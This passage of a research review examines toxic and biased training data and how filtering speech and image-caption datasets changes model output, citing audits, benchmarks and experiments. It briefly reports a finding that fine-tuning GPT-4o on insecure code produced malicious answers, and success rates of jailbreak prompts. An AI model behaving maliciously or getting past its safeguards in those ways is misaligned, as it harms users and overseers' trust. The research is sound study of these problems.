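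The result also doesn't extend to watermarks and subtitles, because Chen and colleagues changed the labels and captions but not the images. Their main experiments also used random noise, whereas a watermark that recurs on a certain kind of picture is structured noise.

Developers can get the benefit without wrong captions. Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the numerical representation of each correct label or caption during training. This lowered the FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones as a group, from 9.44 to 6.91 for one of their ImageNet models and from 19.85 to 17.93 for a model trained on CC3M.

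## Toxic training data and toxic or biased output

A language model that learns to predict insulting replies on a web forum has learned its training data correctly. People wrote those replies in answer to the posts above them, so the replies aren't labeling errors. The same goes for captions that use slurs for the people pictured. Developers don't want a model to write this way, but ordinary training rewards it for doing so.

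More data helps less with toxic text than with random noise. Random mistranslations lose influence as correct translations accumulate, but toxic text has no correct version that could outweigh it. The most common reply to a hostile post may well be hostile, and a model that fits the data well will then produce a hostile reply. To filter out toxic text, someone has to decide what counts as toxic, and a classifier has to apply that decision to billions of documents, making some errors as it does.

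Biased output only partly fits this pattern. Even if captions mention crime more often with pictures of one group than with pictures of another, each caption may be accurate. A model that labels a stranger's portrait "criminal" for that reason is still wrong, much as ImageNet models were wrong when they predicted "carton" because an image contained Chinese characters.

### Toxic continuations of harmless prompts

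*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced a test that researchers still use to measure toxic output. It consists of 100,000 prompts, each the first part of a sentence from the web. A language model continues each prompt, and the Perspective API, an online service, estimates how likely readers are to find the result rude or disrespectful.

The toxicity of the output depends heavily on the prompt. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. Harmless prompts can also lead to toxic output, since a model that writes enough continuations will very likely produce a toxic one. *GLaM* describes even one toxic suggestion in 100 as a serious problem for an application. At that rate, a user who receives 100 suggestions has a 63% chance of seeing at least one that is toxic.

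One would expect this from a model that matches its training data, because people sometimes continue harmless sentences in toxic ways. *RealToxicityPrompts* looked for the cause in two large collections of web text, including GPT-2's training data. Toxic text in the training data is the obvious source, but finding it there doesn't show how much less toxic a model would be without it. Measuring that requires comparing models trained with and without the toxic text, and most of this research came later.

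### Hateful captions in two LAION datasets

A common argument for very large datasets is that scale makes up for noise. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, tested whether it also makes up for hateful content. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the 2.3-billion-pair English part of LAION-5B, sampling 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second. They used the program pysentimiento to estimate separate probabilities that each caption was hateful, targeted at particular people, or aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three probabilities exceeded 50%.

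In LAION-400M, 0.298% of the captions failed, compared with 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, an increase of 15%. The paper gives the increase as nearly 12% because it compares the top of one confidence interval with the bottom of the other. The absolute difference is small, about 46 more captions in every 100,000, but it is consistent across the files that make up each dataset. The rate was between 0.26% and 0.33% in all 32 files of LAION-400M and between about 0.30% and 0.38% in the 128 files of LAION-2B-en.

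The share of hateful captions rose as the dataset grew, and their number rose much more, from about 1.2 million to about 8 million if the samples are representative.

Birhane and colleagues suggest two explanations for the higher rate. LAION's makers lowered the minimum CLIP score from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, and they may also have collected more from low-quality parts of the web. The audit can't separate the two. A lower CLIP threshold admits captions that fit their images less well, and it isn't obvious that such captions would be more hateful.

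The classifier is the main weakness of the audit. In one of the paper's own examples, pysentimiento gave a 52% probability of being aggressive to a caption that begs readers to tell a man to burn his pants. The rates are so low that if the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless captions, a third of those it flagged in LAION-400M would be harmless. Such mistakes should affect both datasets, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate.

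In a second paper on the audit, *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues checked whether LAION's existing labels for unsafe images would have caught the hateful captions. Even strict filtering by these labels left some of the captions in place. The labels are based on the image alone, so an abusive caption on an ordinary photograph passes the filter.

### Faces labeled as criminals

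If the larger dataset contains more hate, models trained on it might be more biased. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested this with 14 CLIP-type models, some trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B-en. They used portraits from the Chicago Face Database of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender. All the portraits show a neutral expression and the same gray T-shirt.

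Each model had to match every portrait with one of eight captions, such as "a photo of a criminal". The other options were a human being, a thief, a suspicious person, an animal and three kinds of ape. The seven offensive labels came from OpenAI's own test of CLIP, and the researchers added "human being". The table shows how often three model designs chose "criminal" for men.

| Model design and training data | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
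|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, LAION-400M | 99.5% | 98.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| ViT-B-32, LAION-2B-en | 79.6% | 51.0% | 33.3% | 9.6% |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-400M | 89.0% | 84.1% | 62.6% | 41.8% |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B-en | 49.5% | 38.5% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| ViT-L-14, LAION-400M | 12.4% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B-en | 77.4% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 28.9% |

ViT-L-14 has 428 million parameters, and the other two models have about 150 million each. With more training data, ViT-L-14 predicted "criminal" more often, by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men, while the two smaller models predicted it less often. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues concluded in their 2023 preprint that bias grew with scale, but they had tested only ViT-L-14. The results from the smaller models considerably weaken that conclusion.

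The result for the large design also rests on very few models. Only one of the 14 was a large model trained on LAION-2B-en. The two large models trained on LAION-400M were snapshots of a single training run, taken after 31 and 32 passes over the data. The comparison is therefore between two training runs, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that these may also have differed in batch size and length of training. Two more runs could easily have changed the result.

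The results also depend on the choice of labels. For Black men, the large model's use of "criminal" rose by about as much as its use of "suspicious person" fell, while "human being" gained only one point. Most of the change for men was therefore from one insulting label to another. The results for women are more worrying, since "human being" lost 56 points for White women and 41 for Latina women. However, few captions on the web call anyone a human being, so this label was probably at a disadvantage from the start. A plain frontal portrait against a white background also resembles a police photograph, which might make the model more likely to choose "criminal" for every group.

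None of this explains the differences between groups, because the portraits were standardized. In five of the six rows, the rate is highest for Black men, followed by Latino, White and Asian men. This ranking seems more reliable than any effect of dataset size. Birhane and colleagues concede that other labels or models could reverse their results, but argue that standard settings and an easy set of photographs should not have produced such results at all.

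Hateful captions are a poor explanation for the large model's behavior, because their share rose by only 15% and the small models trained on the same captions changed in the opposite direction. Ordinary captions are a more likely source of the differences between groups. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, researchers used classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people in the dataset's images, then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. People perceived as Middle Eastern appeared with these words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict, and people perceived as Black 51% more often. People perceived as White or East Asian appeared with them 22% less often. Many of these captions may be accurate news reports, which a hate filter would not remove.

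The labels for race are uncertain. The classifier marked more than half of the people as unclear, and two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier. Gender was easier to judge, so the researchers could test whether associations in the captions carry over to models. They took about 2,300 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated how often the pictures accompanying each word showed women rather than men. These rates predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in how strongly a CLIP model associated the words with women or men, depending on the test photographs. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, they predicted about 64%.

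That is a close fit for such a simple measure, but it doesn't mean the captions caused 60% to 70% of the bias. The test compares words within one dataset, and other web datasets probably associate "sailor" with men too. The Stable Diffusion models had trained on parts of LAION-5B, not on the dataset in which the researchers counted. Training models on data with a deliberately altered gender balance would be a stronger test. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined these words with people perceived as non-White.

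Dataset size may still matter for subtler biases. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested CLIP models for the human habit of judging people's character from their faces. The larger a model's training dataset, the more closely the pattern of its judgments resembled the human pattern. If the data contains people's prejudices, a model that learns the data better will also learn more of those prejudices.

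### Language models trained with and without toxicity filters

The best evidence on filtering comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). They trained 28 language models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. They filtered some versions by removing every document that the Perspective API scored above a threshold between 0.3 and 0.95, and another by removing every document that contained a word from a list of obscenities.

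They then measured toxic output on several sets of prompts, including toxic and harmless ones from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They also fine-tuned each model to recognize toxic text and tested it on four collections of labeled examples. These are the results for the Pile:

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
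| None | 100% | 88.9 | 44.4 | – |
| Score above 0.9 | 97.4% | 80.4 | 41.9 | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 90.8% | 83.3 | 39.9 | −1.0% |
| Score above 0.5 | 80.7% | 83.3 | 35.0 | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.1% | 78.5 | 31.4 | −2.7% |
| Word list | 70.7% | 76.1 | 33.6 | −1.6% |

Filtering lowered toxic output, so toxic training text is a cause of it. But the strictest filter discarded 40% of the data and reduced the toxicity score for harmless prompts by only about 30%. One reason may be that a classifier scores whole documents, so it can miss an insult in a long, otherwise polite text. The effect was larger for prompts about gender, race and religion, where the share of highly toxic continuations fell from 4.6% to 2.2%. The crude word list did about as well as the classifier while discarding a similar share of the data.

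The loss in detection is modest, but it remained after the models had trained on examples of toxic text for that task. A company that wants a model to moderate comments would have reason to avoid such filters. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, detection improved by 1.4% and toxic output rose by 15.6%.

Toxicity filters also made models slightly worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. On C4, the strictest filter lowered the average score by 2.7%. The researchers note that having less data could explain this, but it is probably not the only cause. Removing the most toxic 5% of C4 lowered the average by 0.7%, while removing the least toxic 8% raised it by 1.7%, and even a filter for low-quality text that discarded half the data did not lower the average. Books may be part of the reason, because they contain more profanity and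 sexual content than the other parts of the Pile but are also among its best-written texts. A toxicity filter therefore removes useful writing along with the abuse.

### Dialects and minorities

A toxicity classifier learns from comments people have labeled, and those labels can contain structured noise. If most comments with the word "gay" in the training data are insults, the classifier can learn that the word itself is a sign of toxicity. It will then flag a support group's website. The same can happen with a dialect if annotators often mistake its ordinary expressions for abuse.

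*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) shows how such errors reach language models. The researchers tested detoxified models, which produce less toxic text, on text in African-American English and on text that mentions minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxification made the models worse at predicting all text, but disproportionately so for these two kinds. The quality of the models' continuations also fell when a prompt was in African-American English. The researchers attribute this to false associations in the toxicity datasets, which steer models away from harmless language.

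*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) raises the same concern about filtered training data and measures how much worse filtering makes a model at predicting text. On the most toxic part of C4, an unfiltered model with 1.4 billion parameters had an average loss of 2.62, or a typical probability of 7.3% for each correct token. A model trained on the most strictly filtered data had a loss of 3.52, or a typical probability of 3.0%. Filtering had a smaller effect on the least toxic part of C4, where the probability fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

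The "most toxic" text is whatever the classifier scored highest, so it can include harmless text by or about minorities. A developer may be happy with a model that can't predict abuse, but the model may also become worse at predicting this harmless text. Ordinary test scores would barely show the damage, since such text makes up a small part of most test sets. A developer would have to test each dialect separately to find it.

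Classifiers also miss some harmful data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model behave worse. Some harmful data, such as insecure code, doesn't look toxic, so a toxicity filter would not be expected to flag it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier finding that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code led it to give malicious responses to unrelated prompts.

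### The case for keeping some toxic text

After a language model's main training, developers correct its behavior before most people use it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that toxic training text can make this correction work better.

Their argument concerns how a model represents concepts internally. Researchers often describe a concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers. A model knows more concepts than this space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

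E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1, so the overlap is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. Suppose a developer makes a model less toxic by shifting its internal numbers away from the toxicity direction. A concept that overlaps with toxicity by 0.8 shifts by 80% as much, but with an overlap of 0.2 it shifts by only 20%, so the correction has fewer side effects.

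The researchers first trained tiny models with four internal dimensions on artificial sequences representing 12 concepts. Concepts that were rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell toward the average of about 0.8 as the researchers added more examples. By analogy, a model trained on very little toxic text might represent toxicity in a direction shared with unrelated concepts.

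They then trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and varied 4chan's share of the total from 0 to 25%. To correct the models, they used a form of activation steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers while it generates text. The table compares the model trained without 4chan data and the one trained with 10% 4chan data. It shows toxicity, scored from 0 to 100, on prompts from the ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts collections, and loss on ordinary web text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting that text.

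| 4chan share and steering | ToxiGen | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0%, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0%, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0%, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10%, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10%, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10%, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10%, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, as *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* would predict. When both models were steered with the same strength, the one trained on 4chan data was less toxic. The toxicity of the steered models rose again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, but it stayed below that of the steered model trained without any.

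However, the same steering strength can increase loss more in one model than in another, so it is fairer to compare models with a similar loss. The 4chan model still has a large advantage on ToxiGen. With weak steering, it scored 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the other model only got down to 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts the advantage nearly disappears, with a score of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 against 13.3 at 2.88.

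The losses fit the explanation less well than the toxicity scores do. If toxicity overlapped less with other concepts in the 4chan model, steering should have damaged its other abilities less. But strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the other model. The same setting may have shifted the 4chan model further, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about overlap.

The researchers did not measure entanglement directly in these larger models. They trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic text from the models' activations, and these were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, for the model with the most 4chan data. More of that model's components were also especially good at distinguishing toxic from harmless text. These results show that toxicity is easier to detect inside such a model, which agrees with the better detection in the experiments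 by Longpre and colleagues, but they don't show that toxicity can be changed without affecting other concepts.

Other correction methods gave mixed support. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the model without 4chan data had a toxicity score of 29.7 on *RealToxicityPrompts*, and the model with 10% 4chan data scored 13.0. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the difference was only about two points. The researchers also tried 200 prompts with text designed to defeat a model's safeguards. With strong steering, these prompts succeeded 46% of the time against the model without 4chan data and 38.5% of the time against the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

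Li and colleagues tested only small models trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, which is too limited to support their claim to have definitively answered whether to filter toxic data. They also added an extreme forum to an unusually clean dataset, whereas most developers have to decide whether to remove the few percent of toxic documents already in their web text. The results are still a good reason to judge a filter by how the model behaves after correction, not only before. Developers who publish a model's weights face a different risk, because users can leave out the steering and will then have the more toxic model.

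### How filtering changed the gender balance of DALL·E 2

Filters can also change output unrelated to what they remove. In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described how the company had removed violent and sexual images from its image generator's training data. OpenAI set its classifiers to catch nearly all such images, accepting many false positives. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

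To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered version produced less violent and explicit content, as intended. But when asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, and the filtered version generated almost exclusively men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by only 6%. The company suggested that the dataset may show women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may be biased themselves. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, about the next version of the generator, gives the same two explanations.

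The change in word frequencies seems too small to account for the change in the generated images of CEOs. If 20% of the CEOs in the original training images were women, and the filters removed 14% of the images of women and 6% of the images of men, women would make up 18.6% of the remaining CEOs. Perhaps the filters removed a larger share of the women in business settings, for example because the classifiers mistook some stock photographs for sexual content. The size of the change is also uncertain, because OpenAI published no counts for this prompt.

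To correct this, the company gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs from a dataset that had equal numbers of each. Cats then make up two thirds of the data, but counting every dog image twice restores the balance.

For real images, nobody has to choose the categories. OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the full dataset and not from the filtered one. Each image in the filtered dataset then got this weight:

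w = P(full | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the full dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. A classifier that was too accurate would learn exactly which images the filter removes, so OpenAI used a simple one that recognizes only broad types of image. If the filter removed many images of one type, the remaining images of that type get extra weight.

With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed a bias. But the unfiltered model already generated more men than women as CEOs, and reweighting can only restore the balance of the original data. OpenAI did not design the method to correct that original bias.

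## What filtering and rewriting the data changes

Developers can't check a million hours of subtitles or a billion captions by hand, so they write filters that detect signs of a bad pair, such as a repeated line or a caption that scores as a poor match for its image. These signs are indirect, so a filter keeps some bad pairs and removes some good ones. Because it applies the same rule to every pair, its mistakes tend to be regular, and the bad pairs it misses can contain the structured noise that models learn most easily.

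### Rules that read only the text

The filters that take the least compute don't use the audio or the image. Ngo and colleagues tested several of them on English speech from the web. They trained the same small model (39 million parameters) on each filtered version of their data and averaged its word error rate over 14 collections of short recordings.

| What the filter removes | Hours kept | Average word error rate |
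|---|---|---|
| Only pairs that are not in English | 2,010,447 | 37.2% |
| Transcripts mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case | 1,367,506 | 32.4% |
| Transcripts with repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 22.7% |
| Repeated lines and mostly capitals | 1,139,722 | 21.9% |
| Repeated lines, mostly capitals and mostly lower case | 944,106 | 22.6% |
| Transcripts that disagree with a machine transcript | 908,923 | 20.7% |

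The rule about repeated lines checks whether a line is identical to the one before it. It doesn't compare the text with the audio, but it removed 40% of the hours and lowered the error rate by 14.5 points. Ngo and colleagues explain that repeated lines, which are common in machine-made transcripts, can misalign the text and audio. The model may also have learned to output lines twice, in which case every repeated word would count as an error. The average error rate doesn't separate these two effects.

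Removing more data didn't always help. After repeated lines and all-caps transcripts had been filtered out, filtering out lower-case transcripts as well removed another 196,000 hours and raised the error rate from 21.9% to 22.6%. People who type subtitles by hand may not bother with capitals either, so the rule probably removed some good transcripts. Ngo and colleagues didn't use it for their final dataset.

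Other rules target text that a particular model is known to invent. *Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan et al., 2025) describes a speech dataset in 25 European languages for which Whisper wrote most of the transcripts. The filtering program discards a sample if its text repeats the same sequence of words, contains implausibly long words, or includes a phrase from a list of those Whisper often invents. The French list includes "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada", a subtitle credit for Canada's public broadcaster. "Thank you very much" is also on a list, although speakers often say it in the parliamentary debates that make up much of the dataset.

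Such lists are incomplete. Zolkepli counts about 3,000 phrases in the Granary lists, which he merged into his own much larger collection. Even the merged collection exactly matched only 54% of Whisper large-v3's outputs on audio without speech, so exact matching against the Granary lists alone would miss at least 46% of them.

Another rule in the Granary pipeline drops samples with unusually many or few characters per second of audio. It can catch credits that aren't on any list. A 30-character credit over 30 seconds of closing music has one character per second, whereas ordinary English speech has roughly 15. But the same credit over a three-second clip has ten per second and might well pass.

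### Comparing labels with a model's transcripts

A stronger check uses the audio. A speech recognizer transcribes each recording, and a program removes the recording and its original transcript if the two transcripts differ by more than a set threshold. Ngo and colleagues did this first for whole transcripts, with a threshold of 50%, and then for short segments, with a threshold of 70%. Comparing whole transcripts finds those that belong to another recording. Comparing segments can keep the good parts of a transcript that drifts out of sync with the audio.

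The second comparison is also more likely to find subtitle credits. A four-word credit hardly changes the score of a whole film, but if the recognizer outputs nothing for the closing music, all four words count as errors in that segment. If the recognizer has learned to output the same credit, however, the bad pair will appear to have no errors.

This risk is greatest when a model checks its own training data, as in Matsuura and Mimura's work on 90,000 hours of Japanese speech. Self-checking can still catch isolated errors if the model hasn't memorized them. Their recognizer had 117 million parameters and trained on 72 million samples for about three passes, so it could hardly memorize individual labels. It transcribed what was said in most samples, so a one-off bad label differed from its transcript.

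Matsuura and Mimura also chose a CTC model, a type of recognizer that is less likely to invent text because it predicts characters from the audio without building on the text it has already produced. That should make the check more reliable, but a CTC model could still learn to link a kind of sound directly to a stock phrase. Filters that discard examples with a high training loss have the same weakness, as the invented corpus with silent audio showed.

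They removed the 3 million or so samples whose labels seemed unrelated to the speech, along with others above a chosen character error rate, and trained the recognizer for another 100,000 steps on the rest. They tried thresholds from 0 to 90%, and the best were between 20% and 40%, depending on the test. Thresholds of 10% or less gave little improvement.

Two of their examples, translated from Japanese, show how a strict threshold can remove correct labels. The faulty label "but where the knee bends", for a clip that starts partway through "where", differed from the recognizer's transcript by 25%. Another label, "using lightly grilled sardine", was correct, but the recognizer produced "starting" instead of "sardine", a difference of 11.5%. A threshold of 20% removes only the faulty label, while a threshold of 10% removes both.

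### The cost of keeping only easy examples

A second experiment by Matsuura and Mimura gives better evidence that strict filters remove useful data. They fine-tuned a recognizer on 500,000 samples from each filtered dataset and tested it on Japanese monologues recorded in cafes, museums and beside roads. They chose the samples either at random or by how closely the audio resembled the test recordings. The table gives the character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts wrong, missing and added characters.

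| Largest difference allowed | Random samples | Similar-sounding samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.4% | 37.9% |
| 10% | 37.3% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 36.8% | 35.7% |
| 30% | 36.7% | 35.3% |

The recognizer had an error rate of about 36.8% before this step. Training it on labels that perfectly matched its own transcripts made it worse, even though these were presumably the cleanest labels in the dataset. Every version used the same number of samples, so a shortage of data can't be the reason. The perfect matches were probably easy recordings with little background noise. However, all the versions started from a recognizer trained on data filtered at 30%, which may have favored that threshold.

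Filtering and choosing similar samples together lowered the character error rate on these recordings from 38.8% to 35.3%, a modest but useful gain.

*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports a similar drawback for a much larger system. Nvidia trained Canary-1B-v2 on about 1.7 million hours of speech, then fine-tuned it mainly on a high-quality subset of about 15,000 hours. The word error rate fell from 11.03% to 8.69% on FLEURS, a test with clean recordings, but rose from 8.31% to 10.33% on CoVoST2, which the researchers consider their most spontaneous test. When they shifted gradually toward a more balanced mix of sources, the rates were 8.40% on FLEURS and 8.85% on CoVoST2. They suspect that training only on the clean subset biased the model toward clear speech. The subset also contained less parliamentary speech and more YouTube audio, so clean audio may not be the only cause.

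In *Distil-Whisper* (2023), removing a small share of the training data gave most of the benefit of filtering. Distil-Whisper is a smaller, faster version of Whisper, trained on transcripts that Whisper large-v2 wrote for 21,170 hours of speech. Human transcripts also existed for these recordings, so the developers could discard samples on which Whisper differed too much from the human version. Training on all the data gave an average word error rate of 13.4%. Removing the samples on which Whisper's own error rate was above 80%, only 6.2% of the data, lowered the average to 12.1%. A threshold of 10% removed 45.4% of the data and lowered it to 11.4%. A threshold of 5% removed 60.3% and gave the same result.

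Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore came from removing the worst 6% of samples. The share was even higher on tests from collections outside the training data, where the error rate fell from 9.1% to 7.5% with the loosest filter and never went below 7.3%. A filter that removes only clearly wrong labels can achieve most of the gain with little risk of discarding difficult recordings.

### Scoring captions against images

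The usual check for image-caption pairs is the CLIP score. CLIP turns the image and the caption into two vectors, and the score measures how closely they point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Developers either discard pairs below a minimum score, as LAION's makers did, or keep a fixed percentage of the pairs, taking the highest-scoring ones.

Since 2023, researchers have compared such filters on a benchmark called DataComp. Everyone filters the same pool of image-caption pairs from the web and trains a CLIP model on the remaining pairs with the same recipe, so entries should differ only in the filter. The benchmark then scores each model on 38 tests of image recognition and retrieval (finding the image that belongs to a caption, or the reverse).

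In the benchmark's best-known early result, a model trained on 1.4 billion pairs selected from the largest pool of 12.8 billion recognized ImageNet pictures better than one trained on the whole pool (recounted in Joshi, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Data-Efficient Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining*). The selected pairs had high CLIP scores, but they also contained images similar to those in ImageNet, and that similarity may account for some of the improvement.

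Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, identify a regular error in the score itself. A caption that contains the word "image" or "photo" fits almost any picture fairly well, so it can score highly without describing its own. A very plain picture has the same advantage, because it fits words such as "white" and "empty". Their remedy is to compare each pair with other possible pairings. If s_ij is the CLIP score of image i with caption j, they rate pair i by:

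loss_i = (τ/2) [log Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) + log Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ)] − s_ii

The constant τ comes from CLIP's training, and the sums run over a random batch that includes the pair. A low loss means the image and caption fit each other much better than they fit the rest of the batch.

Suppose a vague caption scores 0.30 with its own image and 0.29 with each of 1,000 other images, while a specific caption scores 0.28 with its own image and 0.10 with each of the others. The vague caption has the higher ordinary CLIP score. With τ = 0.01, the part of the loss that compares a caption with other images is (0.01/2) × ln(1 + 1,000e⁻¹), or about 0.030, for the vague caption and almost zero for the specific one. The new measure therefore ranks the specific caption higher.

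Wang and colleagues combined this measure with a preference for images similar to those in the target tests. This improved ImageNet accuracy by 5.3% and the average over 38 tests by 2.8%, compared with the best earlier method that used only OpenAI's CLIP. Part of this improvement again depends on knowing the tests in advance. When they replaced the test images with a substitute drawn from the training pool, the average improved by 1.9%.

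The correction should matter most for boilerplate. Machine-written captions that all open with "The image shows" contain the word that inflates the score. In a mix of web and generated captions, an ordinary CLIP filter might favor the generated ones partly because of their opening words.

### Filters for printed text and filters trained on cleaner data

CLIP scores are also higher for captions that repeat words printed in the picture, as the experiments on LAION showed. According to Wang and colleagues, a filter called T-MARS uses a text detector to find printed words and removes images in which only those words match the caption. It would remove a poster whose caption just repeats its title, but it could keep a photograph of a bakery with its name above the door if the caption also fits the scene. This is a better rule than removing every image with text, because some models must be able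 to read signs.

Another approach is to train a better filtering model. Data Filtering Networks (DFN) uses scores from a CLIP-style model trained on a high-quality dataset of about 350 million pairs, in place of scores from OpenAI's CLIP. According to Wang and colleagues, the DFN model performs worse than OpenAI's on ordinary tests but is much better at rejecting poor pairs, possibly because OpenAI's model learned from raw web captions and so gives high scores to pairs with some of the same recurring faults. A model trained on few such captions may score them lower, even if it recognizes fewer objects.

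Improvements on top of these methods are smaller. When Wang and colleagues added their own selection to the best combination at the time, which included DFN, the average rose by 0.9%.

Joshi and colleagues instead wanted a small subset from which a model would learn the same things as from the full dataset. They chose image-caption pairs that together preserve the dataset's cross-covariance, the table of associations between image features and text features. On subsets of two caption collections, their method reached more than 2.7 times the ImageNet accuracy of the next best method. It is poorly suited to cleaning data, however, because it should preserve unwanted associations too. If stock captions accompany a certain kind of product photograph in the full dataset, they should also do so in the subset. Joshi and colleagues regard filtering out wrong captions as an essential earlier step.

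More recent filters use larger models or other measures of quality, but not all of them beat filtering by CLIP score. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) describes a filter that favors informative captions, those that greatly narrow down which images are likely. On DataComp's smallest pool, keeping a quarter of the pairs this way raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 to 8 points over no filtering. But the average over all 38 tests hardly changed, and selection by CLIP score was at least as good.

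*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that a language model that can process images made a good data filter for retrieval but helped less with object recognition. The researchers suspect that the model favors fluent captions, though an awkward list of keywords may name an object just as accurately. The best filter for image data therefore depends on which tests matter.

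Filters tested at different times are also becoming harder to compare. DataComp distributes web addresses, not images, and some of the images have disappeared. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports that 11.49 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the smallest pool were still available. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), which tests whether an AI coding agent can design filters by trial and error, reports recovering only 8.77 million. The missing images are unlikely to be a random sample, so a filter tested on the smaller remainder may score differently for reasons unrelated to its quality.

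### Why longer training favors looser filters

Most filters rank the pairs and discard everything below a threshold. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) criticizes earlier work for choosing that threshold without considering how long the model will train. A short training run can use each of the best pairs once, but a long run has to repeat them many times, and the model learns less each time.

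Suppose the first use of a good pair is worth 1 unit and each later use is worth half as much as the one before. The first use of a mediocre pair is worth 0.4. A developer with 10 million good pairs should use only those when training on 10 million examples, or even 20 million, since the second use of a good pair is worth 0.5. But a third use is worth only 0.25, so a developer training on 30 million examples should add 10 million mediocre pairs instead of using the good ones a third time. A filter that was best for the shorter runs is too strict for this one.

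*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* estimates such effects for real data. It divides web pairs into pools by quality, fits a separate formula to each pool for how useful it remains during training, and uses these formulas to predict the accuracy of a model trained on a mixture of pools. A developer can then choose a filtering threshold that suits the amount of computation they plan to use.

This is a problem for much of the evidence about filters, because researchers usually test them on small models and short runs. Distil-Whisper chose a threshold of 10% after trial runs with two passes over the data, and noted that longer training might have favored a looser one. Ngo and colleagues compared their filters on their smallest model.

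The argument for keeping more data when more computation is available applies only to pairs that are merely less useful, such as those with blurry pictures or short captions. A misaligned pair that belongs to a regular pattern, such as credits matched with silent audio, can make a model worse even the first time it is used.

### Languages and regions that filters remove

Filters make more errors on some kinds of data than on others. Koluguri and colleagues kept 61% of their roughly 1.06 million hours of audio, but only about 20% of the Bulgarian and Ukrainian recordings from YODAS. They attribute these losses to inaccurate language labels, and some of the discarded recordings were in another language. But the pipeline also uses Whisper to identify the language, and Whisper is less accurate for languages with little training data, so the pipeline can discard a correctly labeled Bulgarian recording.

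Losing correct data hurts languages with little data the most. After all filtering, Granary contained about 275,000 hours of English for speech recognition and 933 hours of Ukrainian.

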